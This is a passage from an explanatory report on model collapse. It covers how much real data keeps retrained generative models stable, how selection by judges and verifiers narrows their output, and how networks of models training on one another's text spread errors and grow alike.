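About 38,000 real values would do as well. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would reduce the error by less than 4%, because the second term doesn't depend on the amount of data.

This limit depends on how wrong the generated data is and on what the developer measures. Kang and colleagues, for example, made pretraining more efficient by adding web pages that a model had rephrased once.

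Accumulation can also run into practical limits. A developer who can't afford to train on the whole pool may use a sample instead. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the loss then appears to stabilise in experiments, but that nobody had proved it does. The pool may also fill with generated data too quickly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues discuss an image experiment in which collapse seemed to occur only when each round added twice as much generated data as the pool already held.

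### How much real data is enough

The share of real data that makes retraining safe depends on the kind of model, the size of its errors and whether old data is kept. The most precise results from 2026 concern image models and mathematical theory.

In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In each round of training, a share α of the data is fresh real data and the rest comes from the latest model. If each round's error is small, the contribution of an error made m rounds ago is multiplied by (1 − α)^(2m). After ten rounds, about 12% of an error's contribution remains with 10% fresh data, and about a millionth with 50%.

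If every round adds an error of the same size, the total error levels off at roughly 1/(1 − (1 − α)²) times that size, where α is the fraction of fresh data. The multiplier is 5.3 with 10% fresh data, 1.3 with 50% and 1.01 with 90%. The researchers observed the same pattern over 20 rounds with a simple artificial dataset. The output spread out progressively with 10% fresh data, deteriorated moderately with 50% and stayed stable with 90%.

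Diffusion models would still have this problem even if they learned perfectly. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), the same three researchers point out that these models stop slightly before removing all the noise, to keep the calculation stable. Each round therefore blurs the data a little more, and fine structure disappears first. Fresh data limits the blurring, and stopping later in each successive round can prevent it from building up.

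Marchi and colleagues looked for a ratio of human to generated data that would guarantee stability for models that choose from a fixed list of outcomes. They argue that earlier theory made this look easier than it is because it used ordinary geometric distance. Suppose there are a million possible outcomes, and one model uses only the first half while another uses only the second half, each choosing among its outcomes equally often. Their outputs never overlap, so a measure that accounts for overlap puts them as far apart as possible, but the ordinary distance between their probabilities is only 0.002.

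Under this stricter measure, the formula requires more than two million human examples for every generated one when there are 1,000 equally likely outcomes at temperature 1. Meeting this requirement guarantees stability, but a model that falls short of it won't necessarily collapse. In the example of estimating a mean, keeping the original data bounded the error without any new human data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that a model can avoid collapse even when it trains only on another model's output, if that other model is stable.

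How much real data seems sufficient also depends on what the developer checks. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained a generator of small clothing images for six rounds on mixtures of real and generated examples, some of them deliberately distorted. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Other images had moved into the category as typical bags left it, so counting bags alone would have missed the loss.

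## What happens when a model chooses which generated data to keep

Retraining on a random sample of model output loses rare content by chance. Developers usually generate more text than they need and have a model or program choose what to keep. Selection can stop the deterioration, but it also pushes every round towards the same kinds of output.

### Two selection loops

The simplest loop is rejection sampling:

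1. The model writes several answers to each prompt, for example eight.
2. A judge, a reward model or a program scores them.
3. A script keeps the best answer, or every answer that passes, and discards the rest.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the kept answers and starts again with the new model.

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) describes three well-known methods for choosing which generated data to keep. STaR keeps worked solutions that reach the correct final answer. ReST ranks answers with a reward model trained on human preferences. ReST-EM is similar, but fine-tunes the base model in each round instead of continuing from the previous round's model.

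In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers to a prompt and then scores them itself. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, and the developer trains the model on many such pairs, often with DPO. The updated model writes and scores the answers in the next round, so the scoring changes along with the writing. New prompts may come from outside the model, but nothing outside it corrects its judgments.

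### How a mild preference takes over

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) derived the long-run effect of repeated selection in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their model, a judge picks one of K candidates, with the probability of picking candidate x proportional to exp(r(x)), where r is the reward. With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

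Let p_t(x) be the probability that the model writes x after t rounds. If K is very large, the candidates contain each output in proportion to p_t(x). The judge then picks x with probability

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) exp(r(x))/Z_t,

where Z_t is the average of exp(r) over the model's output. A model that learns the kept data perfectly will write x with this probability in the next round. Each round multiplies by exp(r(x)) again, so after t rounds

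p_t(x) is proportional to p_0(x) exp(t·r(x)).

Suppose a model writes letters in two equally good styles, half in each, and the judge favours one style by odds of 1.5 to 1. After ten rounds of selection, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the favoured style makes up 98% of the letters and the effective number of styles has fallen from 2 to 1.09.

Choosing from pairs is slower, because the judge can't change the mix when both letters have the same style. If the favoured style's share is p, its share in the next round is p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6, which simplifies to p(1.2 − 0.2p).

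| Round | Favoured style, very many candidates | Favoured style, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 5 | 88% | 74% |
| 10 | 98% | 89% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 98.7% |

In theory, the loop converges on the highest-reward outputs that the first model could produce, assuming that the model can represent any distribution and learns the kept data exactly, and that rewards have an upper limit and stay the same from round to round. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to one another, but outputs that score even slightly lower eventually disappear.

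Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r). Selection works only when candidates differ in reward, and it gradually removes those differences. With very many candidates, t rounds of selection have the same effect as reinforcement learning with a penalty of weight 1/t for moving away from the starting model, so the equivalent penalty weakens with each round.

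They tested this with an image generator and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images, of which 2,500 were kept. When the reward was the probability that a classifier assigned to "airplane", the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever label it chose. This reward didn't explicitly favour any class, but the class proportions still became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

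### What real data changes

Adding real data to every round stops the favoured style from taking over completely. In the letter example with very many candidates, if the real letters are split evenly between the two styles, the favoured style settles at 87% when a tenth of the training data is real, 59% when half is real and 51% when nine tenths is real. Some bias remains because the judge reintroduces it each round.

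Ferbach and colleagues proved a limit on how far the model can drift from the real data, but only if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates the judge chooses from. That is less than half for pairs and less than a quarter for four candidates. As the letter example shows, a loop can also settle down when the share is higher. In Ferbach and colleagues' image test with the confidence reward, selected images made up a third of the data. The classes stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

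Real data also makes the result less sensitive to small changes in the judge. Without real data, two styles with equal rewards would stay at 50% each, but if the odds change to 1.01 to 1, one of them eventually takes over. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) proved in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that selection without real data is unstable in this way even when the people choosing have varied tastes. When the share of real data exceeds 1 − 1/K, the loop converges to a single result, and small changes in reward have only a limited effect on it.

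The preferences of whoever chooses the data may also change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, modelled users whose preferences drift towards whatever the generator shows them. When users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, the generator moved towards cats instead. With 90% real data, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

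These tests used a much stronger preference than the letter example. At the start, the selection rule was about 148 times as likely to pick an image clearly of the favoured class as one that clearly wasn't. The study also concerns human users. The judge in self-rewarding training changes too, but it may not drift in the same way.

### Taste and correctness

A proof checker, a unit test (a small program that checks whether code works) or an answer key rejects wrong answers and treats all correct ones alike. In the idealised model, one round of this selection removes every wrong answer, and further rounds change nothing. By contrast, a judge that scores some answers higher than others keeps changing the mix for as long as those differences in score remain.

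Even a perfect check of the model's answers can skew the training data toward easier problems. If a model solves an easy problem in all eight attempts and a hard one in only one of eight, keeping every correct answer gives the easy problem eight times as many examples. A problem that the model never solves adds no examples.

Amin and colleagues tested a way to correct for this with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They trained it for five rounds on school maths problems or short programming tasks. One version trained on all its own answers and another only on the correct ones. A third also received answers to the problems it had failed. These came from the original Gemma model, which made a fixed number of attempts at those problems. When every attempt failed, the researchers included a wrong answer.

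| Training data | Maths test | Code test | Code training tasks, one attempt | Code training tasks, any of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% | 27.4% | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| All generated answers | 15.3% | 19.4% | 22.7% | 39.6% |
| Correct answers only | 37.1% | 32.0% | 62.6% | 69.0% |
| Correct answers and outside answers | 44.6% | 32.8% | 69.0% | 84.0% |

Keeping only correct answers turned a decline into a gain. On maths, this method did as well as one round of training on human-written solutions, which gave 36.9%. The paper also proves that, under ideal conditions, the loop approaches perfect accuracy even if only a small fixed share of the outside answers is correct. Both the proof and the experiments assume a reliable check of the model's own answers, so they show that the loop can work with poor outside data but not whether it can work with a poor check.

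The last two columns give some evidence about variety. Training on correct answers nearly tripled success on the first attempt but left success within 32 attempts almost unchanged, so the model became more reliable at tasks it could already solve sometimes but didn't solve a wider range. With no selection, first-attempt success stayed the same while success within 32 attempts fell by 30 percentage points, so the correct answers had become concentrated on fewer tasks. Training on outside answers helped the model solve a wider range of tasks. These figures only count how many of the training tasks the model solved, so they don't measure variety in wording, methods or opinions.

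### How good a verifier has to be

Many tasks have no perfect check. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how accurate an imperfect verifier must be when a model learns to sort items into two classes. Let p be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a correct label, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the kept data if

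(1 − p)φ > pψ, or p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

Suppose 70% of the labels are wrong, and the verifier keeps 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 labels, it keeps 27 correct and 21 wrong. Because most of the kept labels are correct, a student with unlimited data would learn the right rule. If more than 75% of the original labels were wrong, most of the kept labels would be wrong too, and the student would learn the opposite rule. A verifier that makes the same mistakes as the generator keeps more of the wrong labels, which lowers this threshold.

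Feng and colleagues then trained a small network, the generator, to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. It was right about 20% of the time. A new network trained on 10 million of its unchecked answers did worse than the generator, while keeping only the correct answers nearly doubled the accuracy. With a verifier that kept every correct answer and just over half of the wrong ones, the new network roughly matched the generator.

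According to the formula, when 80% of the answers are wrong, a verifier could keep at most a quarter of the wrong ones. The limit was probably higher in the real task because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, whereas with two classes every wrong label makes the same mistake. The formula was better at predicting which verifiers would produce better students than at predicting the exact threshold.

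The same network was bad at choosing among its own answers. At least one of its 50 candidates was right for 60.4% of the matrices, but the one it gave the highest probability was right for only 19.2%. Self-selection worked better for news summaries. Llama 2 7B wrote summaries, and training on the ones that were most predictable to it produced a better model than Llama 2 7B itself. A version of Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2 7B, but using it to select from Llama 2's summaries worked about as well as selecting at random.

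Feng and colleagues suggest that self-selection picked summaries that were easy to learn. The pool also included articles the generator hadn't trained on, so the new model received some new information. A model that writes better therefore isn't always better at selecting data, and a gain from self-selection doesn't prove that the model can detect its own mistakes.

### Early gains from a biased verifier

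Improvement over a few rounds doesn't guarantee improvement over many. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a verifier that accepts data consistent with its estimate of the truth. They proved that, in linear regression, the retrained model can converge on the verifier's estimate if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but on the same estimate.

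Suppose the true value is 0, the verifier's estimate is 1 and the model starts at −2. If each round moves the model halfway to the verifier's estimate, its values are −2, −0.5, 0.25, 0.625 and 0.81. The error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises towards 1. A developer who stopped after two rounds would conclude that selection worked well. If the developer used the same verifier to measure progress, every later round would also look like an improvement.

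Yi and colleagues first trained a generator of handwritten digits on only 500 real images. After 40 rounds of selection by a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator came close to one trained on all 60,000, because the verifier added information that the generator lacked. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or its images got worse.

They also retrained a 135-million-parameter language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds. With selection, its scores rose at first and then levelled off, but they showed no clear gain without it. The selection method compared each summary with one written by a person, so this test doesn't show how a biased judge would affect a language model.

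### When selection causes the collapse

Keeping all earlier data limits the damage from random errors, but it doesn't protect against biased selection. For example, a developer might draw new values from a bell curve each round, add only the half closest to its centre to the data, and refit the curve. That half has about 14% of the curve's variance. Even if the developer keeps all the earlier data, the expected variance falls to about 14% of the original after ten rounds and 2% after a hundred.

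*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the variance shrinks towards zero when a selector favours values near a fixed target. It shrinks roughly as a power of the number of rounds, quickly at first and then slowly. In an otherwise identical loop with 200 values per round, keeping all the data would preserve about 99% of the variance on average.

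The study was motivated by organisations such as hospitals, which can't share records and may judge generated data against their own unrepresentative ones. Qiao and colleagues simulated this with images, giving each of ten parties a skewed part of a dataset. They measured recall, which is how much of the real images' variety the generated images cover, on a scale from 0 to 1. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, random selection scored 0.48, while three existing selection methods that used skewed references scored between 0.35 and 0.47. But on photographs of faces, all three did better than random selection.

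### Selecting for variety

One method that Qiao and colleagues propose gives less weight to each additional similar image. Every party scores the images, and the method totals each party's scores for the images already kept. It then keeps the image that most increases the sum of ln(1 + total) over the parties.

Suppose the method has kept one image that scores 1 with party A and 0 with party B. A second image like it would add ln 3 − ln 2, or about 0.41. An image that scores 0.6 with party B and 0 with party A would add ln 1.6, or about 0.47, so the method chooses that one despite its lower score. A judge that scores each image on its own can't account for the images already kept.

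On CIFAR-10, this method raised recall to 0.58. A second method, which combined the parties' data into a shared reference but did not discount similar images, scored 0.57, so the broader reference may explain most of the gain on that dataset. On the other two datasets, the method with the discount had a clearer lead, at 0.71 compared with 0.62 and 0.63. The methods differ in other ways too, so the discount may not be the only reason.

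A simpler method is to set a quota for each category. Yi and colleagues kept the best 10% of images of each digit, because easy digits would otherwise have crowded out the rest. This guaranteed an equal number of each digit, but not varied handwriting within each one. They suspect the verifier still rejected too many of the forms that were harder to generate.

Developers can also keep the selection rule and choose real data that counteracts it. Wei and colleagues wanted four of the ten image classes to each keep at least 8% of the output, and assumed that real images of those classes were expensive to collect. An even mix of real images failed to achieve this at half of the training data but succeeded at 80%, at a cost of 65,600 units. A mix designed to protect the four classes succeeded at a third of the data and cost about 44,000 units. Like a quota, this method protects only the kinds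 of output that the developer has thought to list.

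## What happens when several models train on one another's output

Each loop described so far contains one model. The web contains text from many models, so a developer who trains on a new crawl takes in other companies' output as well as its own. One model's deterioration can then spread to others, but a model can also learn information that its own data lacked.

### Which models collapse

In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su draw each model as a point, with an arrow to every model that trains on its output. A model that trains on its own output has an arrow to itself. Points with no incoming arrows are fixed sources, which can be real data or models that their developers no longer update.

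In each round, every learning model retrains on new data from the points with arrows to it. To find out which models collapse:

1. Start at the fixed sources and follow the arrows, marking every model you reach.
2. The learning models without a mark form an isolated group, because nothing from a fixed source ever reaches them. They all collapse.
3. Start at this group and follow the arrows again. Every model you reach collapses too, even if it has a mark.

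All other learning models avoid collapse. A model collapses if its expected error, divided by the error it would have after training on the same amount of real data, grows without limit as the rounds continue.

### The same share of real data, with opposite results

Suppose three models estimate the mean of a bell curve with known variance σ², using n values in each round. Model A trains only on its own output, so its expected squared error again grows by σ²/n each round and reaches 100σ²/n after 99 rounds of retraining.

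Model B takes half its values from reality and half from its own previous version. It therefore inherits half its previous error, which contributes a quarter as much once squared, and adds a new sampling error of σ²/n. If v is the squared error at which B settles, then

v = v/4 + σ²/n, so v = (4/3)σ²/n.

Model C also takes half its values from reality, but the other half comes from A. In the round after A's 99th, C's expected squared error is

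100σ²/(4n) + σ²/n = 26σ²/n.

With n real values, the error would be σ²/n. C's error keeps growing by σ²/(4n) each round, so C collapses and B doesn't, although both use the same amount of real data. A's output stops helping C once A has retrained three times. After that, C would have a lower error, 2σ²/n, if it used only its n/2 real values.

The condition shows which models eventually collapse, but not how soon. If only a tenth of C's data came from A, C's error would have taken 100 rounds to double, reaching 2σ²/n at the same point, and would still grow without limit.

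Making one more model learn from another can destabilise a whole network of models. In one of the simulations by Wu, Zhou and Su, five models were linked and the first never changed. Over 50 rounds, every model's error stayed within five times the error from real data. The researchers then made the first model learn from the second, which already learned from the first. This pair received no data from outside, and its errors spread to the other three models. All five deteriorated, including one that also received real data, and the largest error exceeded 80 times the real-data level. Image generators showed the same contrast with handwritten digits and small photographs.

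The proofs cover linear regression and a broad family of standard statistical estimators. They assume that all the models have the same target and can represent it exactly, that every arrow supplies at least a fixed minimum share of the learner's data, and that datasets don't grow too quickly. Without the minimum share, C could reduce A's share to 1/√t in round t, and C's error would then stay at 2σ²/n however bad A became.

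A developer who includes human text in every training set gives its model a path from a fixed source. If all developers do this, no model is in the isolated group, so none collapses by this definition. The theory guarantees only that the errors stop growing relative to the real-data level, not that they are small. It also doesn't cover consistent errors.

### One model or sixteen

Models that train only on one another's output form an isolated group, so by this condition they all collapse, however many there are. The number of models can still affect how fast they deteriorate. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West fine-tuned identical copies of a small pretrained model on separate random slices of a Wikipedia collection, totaling 800,000 tokens. Each copy then wrote continuations of passages from its slice. The researchers pooled and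 shuffled this output, divided it evenly among the copies and fine-tuned them again. They compared one, two, four and 16 copies over ten rounds, keeping the total amount of data the same, and measured perplexity on real articles.

A single model did best at first because it trained on all the data instead of a slice, but it deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 models started badly and then improved. Averaged over the whole run, four models did best, both with OPT-125m and with GPT-2, another small model. When the researchers extended the OPT-125m runs to 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising. With a 350-million-parameter version of OPT, 16 models did best over ten rounds.

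Replacing 10% of the generated data with original articles in each round helped the single model most. This narrowed the gap between one model and many but had little effect on which number of models worked best.

Splitting the data brings no benefit in the mean example. If 16 models each estimate the mean from a sixteenth of the values, each has 16 times the squared sampling error, and averaging their estimates only cancels that increase. The pool drifts about as fast as a single model would, while the individual models are less accurate. The benefit in the experiment must come from something the example leaves out.

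One possible explanation is that each of the 16 models trains on only about 50,000 tokens per round, so poor data changes it less. Hodel and West agree that smaller datasets become an advantage once the data is bad enough, but their follow-up tests suggest that dataset size doesn't explain the whole difference. They propose that a model learns more from another model's output than from its own, which mostly repeats what it already predicts.

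Hodel and West measure diversity as the effective number of models, so 16 equally weighted copies count as 16. This overstates how much the copies differed, since they all began with the same parameters and trained on random parts of one small corpus. Models from 16 companies would differ in many more ways. Hodel and West recommend monitoring how similar AI models are and subsidising specialised ones. But experiments with models of at most 355 million parameters can't show how much variety would be enough.

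### Models that improve and become alike

Exchanging output can help models whose training data differs. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) fine-tuned three copies of OPT-350m, one on school maths problems and two on different sets of science questions. They continued training for 15 rounds, varying how much of the data came from the models' pooled output.

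Without generated data, a model's loss on another model's task was about 3, compared with about 2 for the model that specialised in it. When half the data was generated, both had a loss of about 2. The models had gained skills from one another and performed similarly, though they may still have given different answers. The generators also completed prompts from the private datasets, so some human-written questions may have passed between the models along with the generated text.

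Vu and colleagues found a similar benefit in linear regression, where each model's private data may cover only some of the variables. Small or moderate amounts of generated data can fill these gaps and make every model more accurate, but the error rises again as the generated share approaches 100%.

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analysed networks in which each model keeps its own real data and the arrows have different weights. A change in one model's output alters the models that train on it, and can return to the first model through a loop. They give each arrow a gain, which is the receiving model's sensitivity to generated data multiplied by the arrow's share of that data. They prove that the network settles if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and changes shrink as they circulate, which requires the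 gains around every loop to multiply to less than 1. If two models learn only from each other's output and their own real data, with gains of 0.5 and 1.5, the product is 0.75 and a small disturbance fades. With gains of 0.8 and 1.5, the product is 1.2 and the guarantee no longer applies.

A network that settles can still make its models more alike. Suppose one developer has only formal letters and another has only informal ones. Each trains its model half on its own real letters and half on the other model's output. If f and g are the shares of formal letters that the two models eventually write, then

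f = 1/2 + g/2 and g = f/2,

so f is two thirds and g is one third. The gap between the models has shrunk from 100 percentage points to 33, and the variance between them to a ninth of its original value.

Wei and colleagues derive a general limit for networks in which the links run equally in both directions. The variance between models falls to at most

1/(1 + λμ)²

of the variance between their real datasets. Here λ is the ratio of generated to real data, and μ measures how well connected the network is. In the letter example λ is 1 and μ is 2. If each model's generated half came equally from both models, μ would be 1 and a quarter of the variance would remain.

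In this example, half of all letters are still formal, but each model now writes both kinds. Models can therefore become more alike without reducing the variety of their combined output, if they reproduce their training data accurately.

Wei and colleagues tested the theory with four image generators, giving one all ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and each of the others two or three. More generated data and more links between the generators generally made their output more alike. Generators that trained only on real data and their own output were an exception, staying different because they deteriorated in different ways.

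### How alike current models are

If language models have been learning from one another, their answers should have grown more alike. The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. The researchers turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

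The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both used phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching".

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers to the same request are even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models. They paired answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, so the lowest average similarities between models are no higher than one would expect from answers with different ideas.

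Some repetition remains, since 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in the original study. But the 61% comes from a test of how often a single model repeats itself, so it is weak evidence that different models resemble one another.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label the metaphor for time in each answer. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Among the 617 that gave a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the frequency of rivers in the answers may partly reflect what people write. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them.

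Other studies did compare models with people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 models in several languages, with about three human annotators per prompt. In 245 of the 253 pairs of models, the two models' answers were more alike than those of different people. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found the same on standard creativity tests, even after accounting for the structure of the answers. These results are better evidence than the original scores that models' answers are unusually similar.

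The trend over time depends on what researchers measure. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 features of their answers. For each feature, they calculated a score that is 1 when answers from two different models differ no more than answers from the same model do, and 0 when they differ as much as randomly paired answers. The score was 0.91 for embeddings, 0.34 for one measure of shared wording and 0.10 for the way answers ended. The models mostly expressed similar content in different words.

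The researchers then compared releases from 2024 and 2026 in five families of open models. The distance between models fell by 10% by the embedding measure but rose by 9.6% when the researchers matched answers sentence by sentence. Sentence matching agreed better with people's judgments of meaning, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.42 for the embedding measure. The distance between models clearly changed on 21 features and grew on 14 of them. Over the same period, repeated answers from one model became more alike on 17 of the 22 features that clearly changed.

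These trends don't fit a simple account in which models steadily converge by learning from one another, but they don't rule out such learning, because other changes in training could have pushed the models apart. Qiu and colleagues also could not keep model size and architecture constant across releases.

### Why similarity doesn't reveal its cause

Models can resemble one another without having trained on one another's output, because developers draw on much of the same human writing. Vu and colleagues went through the published data sources of nine early models and found repeated use of Common Crawl, Wikipedia and collections of books.

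Later stages of training can also make models' answers more similar. Qiu and colleagues found that the embedding distance between Olmo 3's and Tülu 3's answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training. The same developer built both pipelines, so similar data and methods could both have contributed.

Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines and contamination with generated data as possible causes of the similarity they found. They say the exact causes are unclear because companies don't disclose their training details.

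Several models can make the same mistake without having trained on one another's output, because a question can mislead each of them independently. Shared mistakes still seem to be stronger evidence of such training than shared correct answers, which good models should give anyway. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes many shared errors to wrong options that seemed attractive. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models on 46 difficult science questions and found six that all of them got wrong. The possible explanations included biases from similar pretraining data, common misconceptions and faulty questions.

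Some models agree too closely for these explanations to be convincing. On one collection of tests, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the total, so the figure is based on more than a handful of cases. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. The models probably have a common origin, but we can't tell from the answers alone whether it was a dataset, a teacher model or a base model.

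### Training on other developers' models

Developers' own documents are better evidence of who trains on whose output. Wei and colleagues give two older examples from Microsoft. Orca learned from answers by ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Phi-3's training relied heavily on text written by larger language models.

The open projects described earlier are newer examples. Most of Olmo 3's reasoning examples came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the K2 models learned partly from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-6 Astra's training data also came partly from third-party models, which OpenAI doesn't name.

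Most of the generators these open projects name have published weights. A downloaded copy doesn't change, so it is a fixed source in the graph. K2's models can inherit GPT-OSS-120B's mistakes, but the mistakes in that copy won't grow from one round to the next. The developer of a commercial chatbot, however, may retrain it on data that includes its students' output.

The web can close such a loop without any agreement between companies. If people publish text from K2's models, OpenAI can collect it through Common Crawl, which the Astra summary also lists. The summary gives no amounts, so an outsider can identify some of the links between models but not how much data passes along each one. Those amounts determine how quickly errors spread and how alike the models become.
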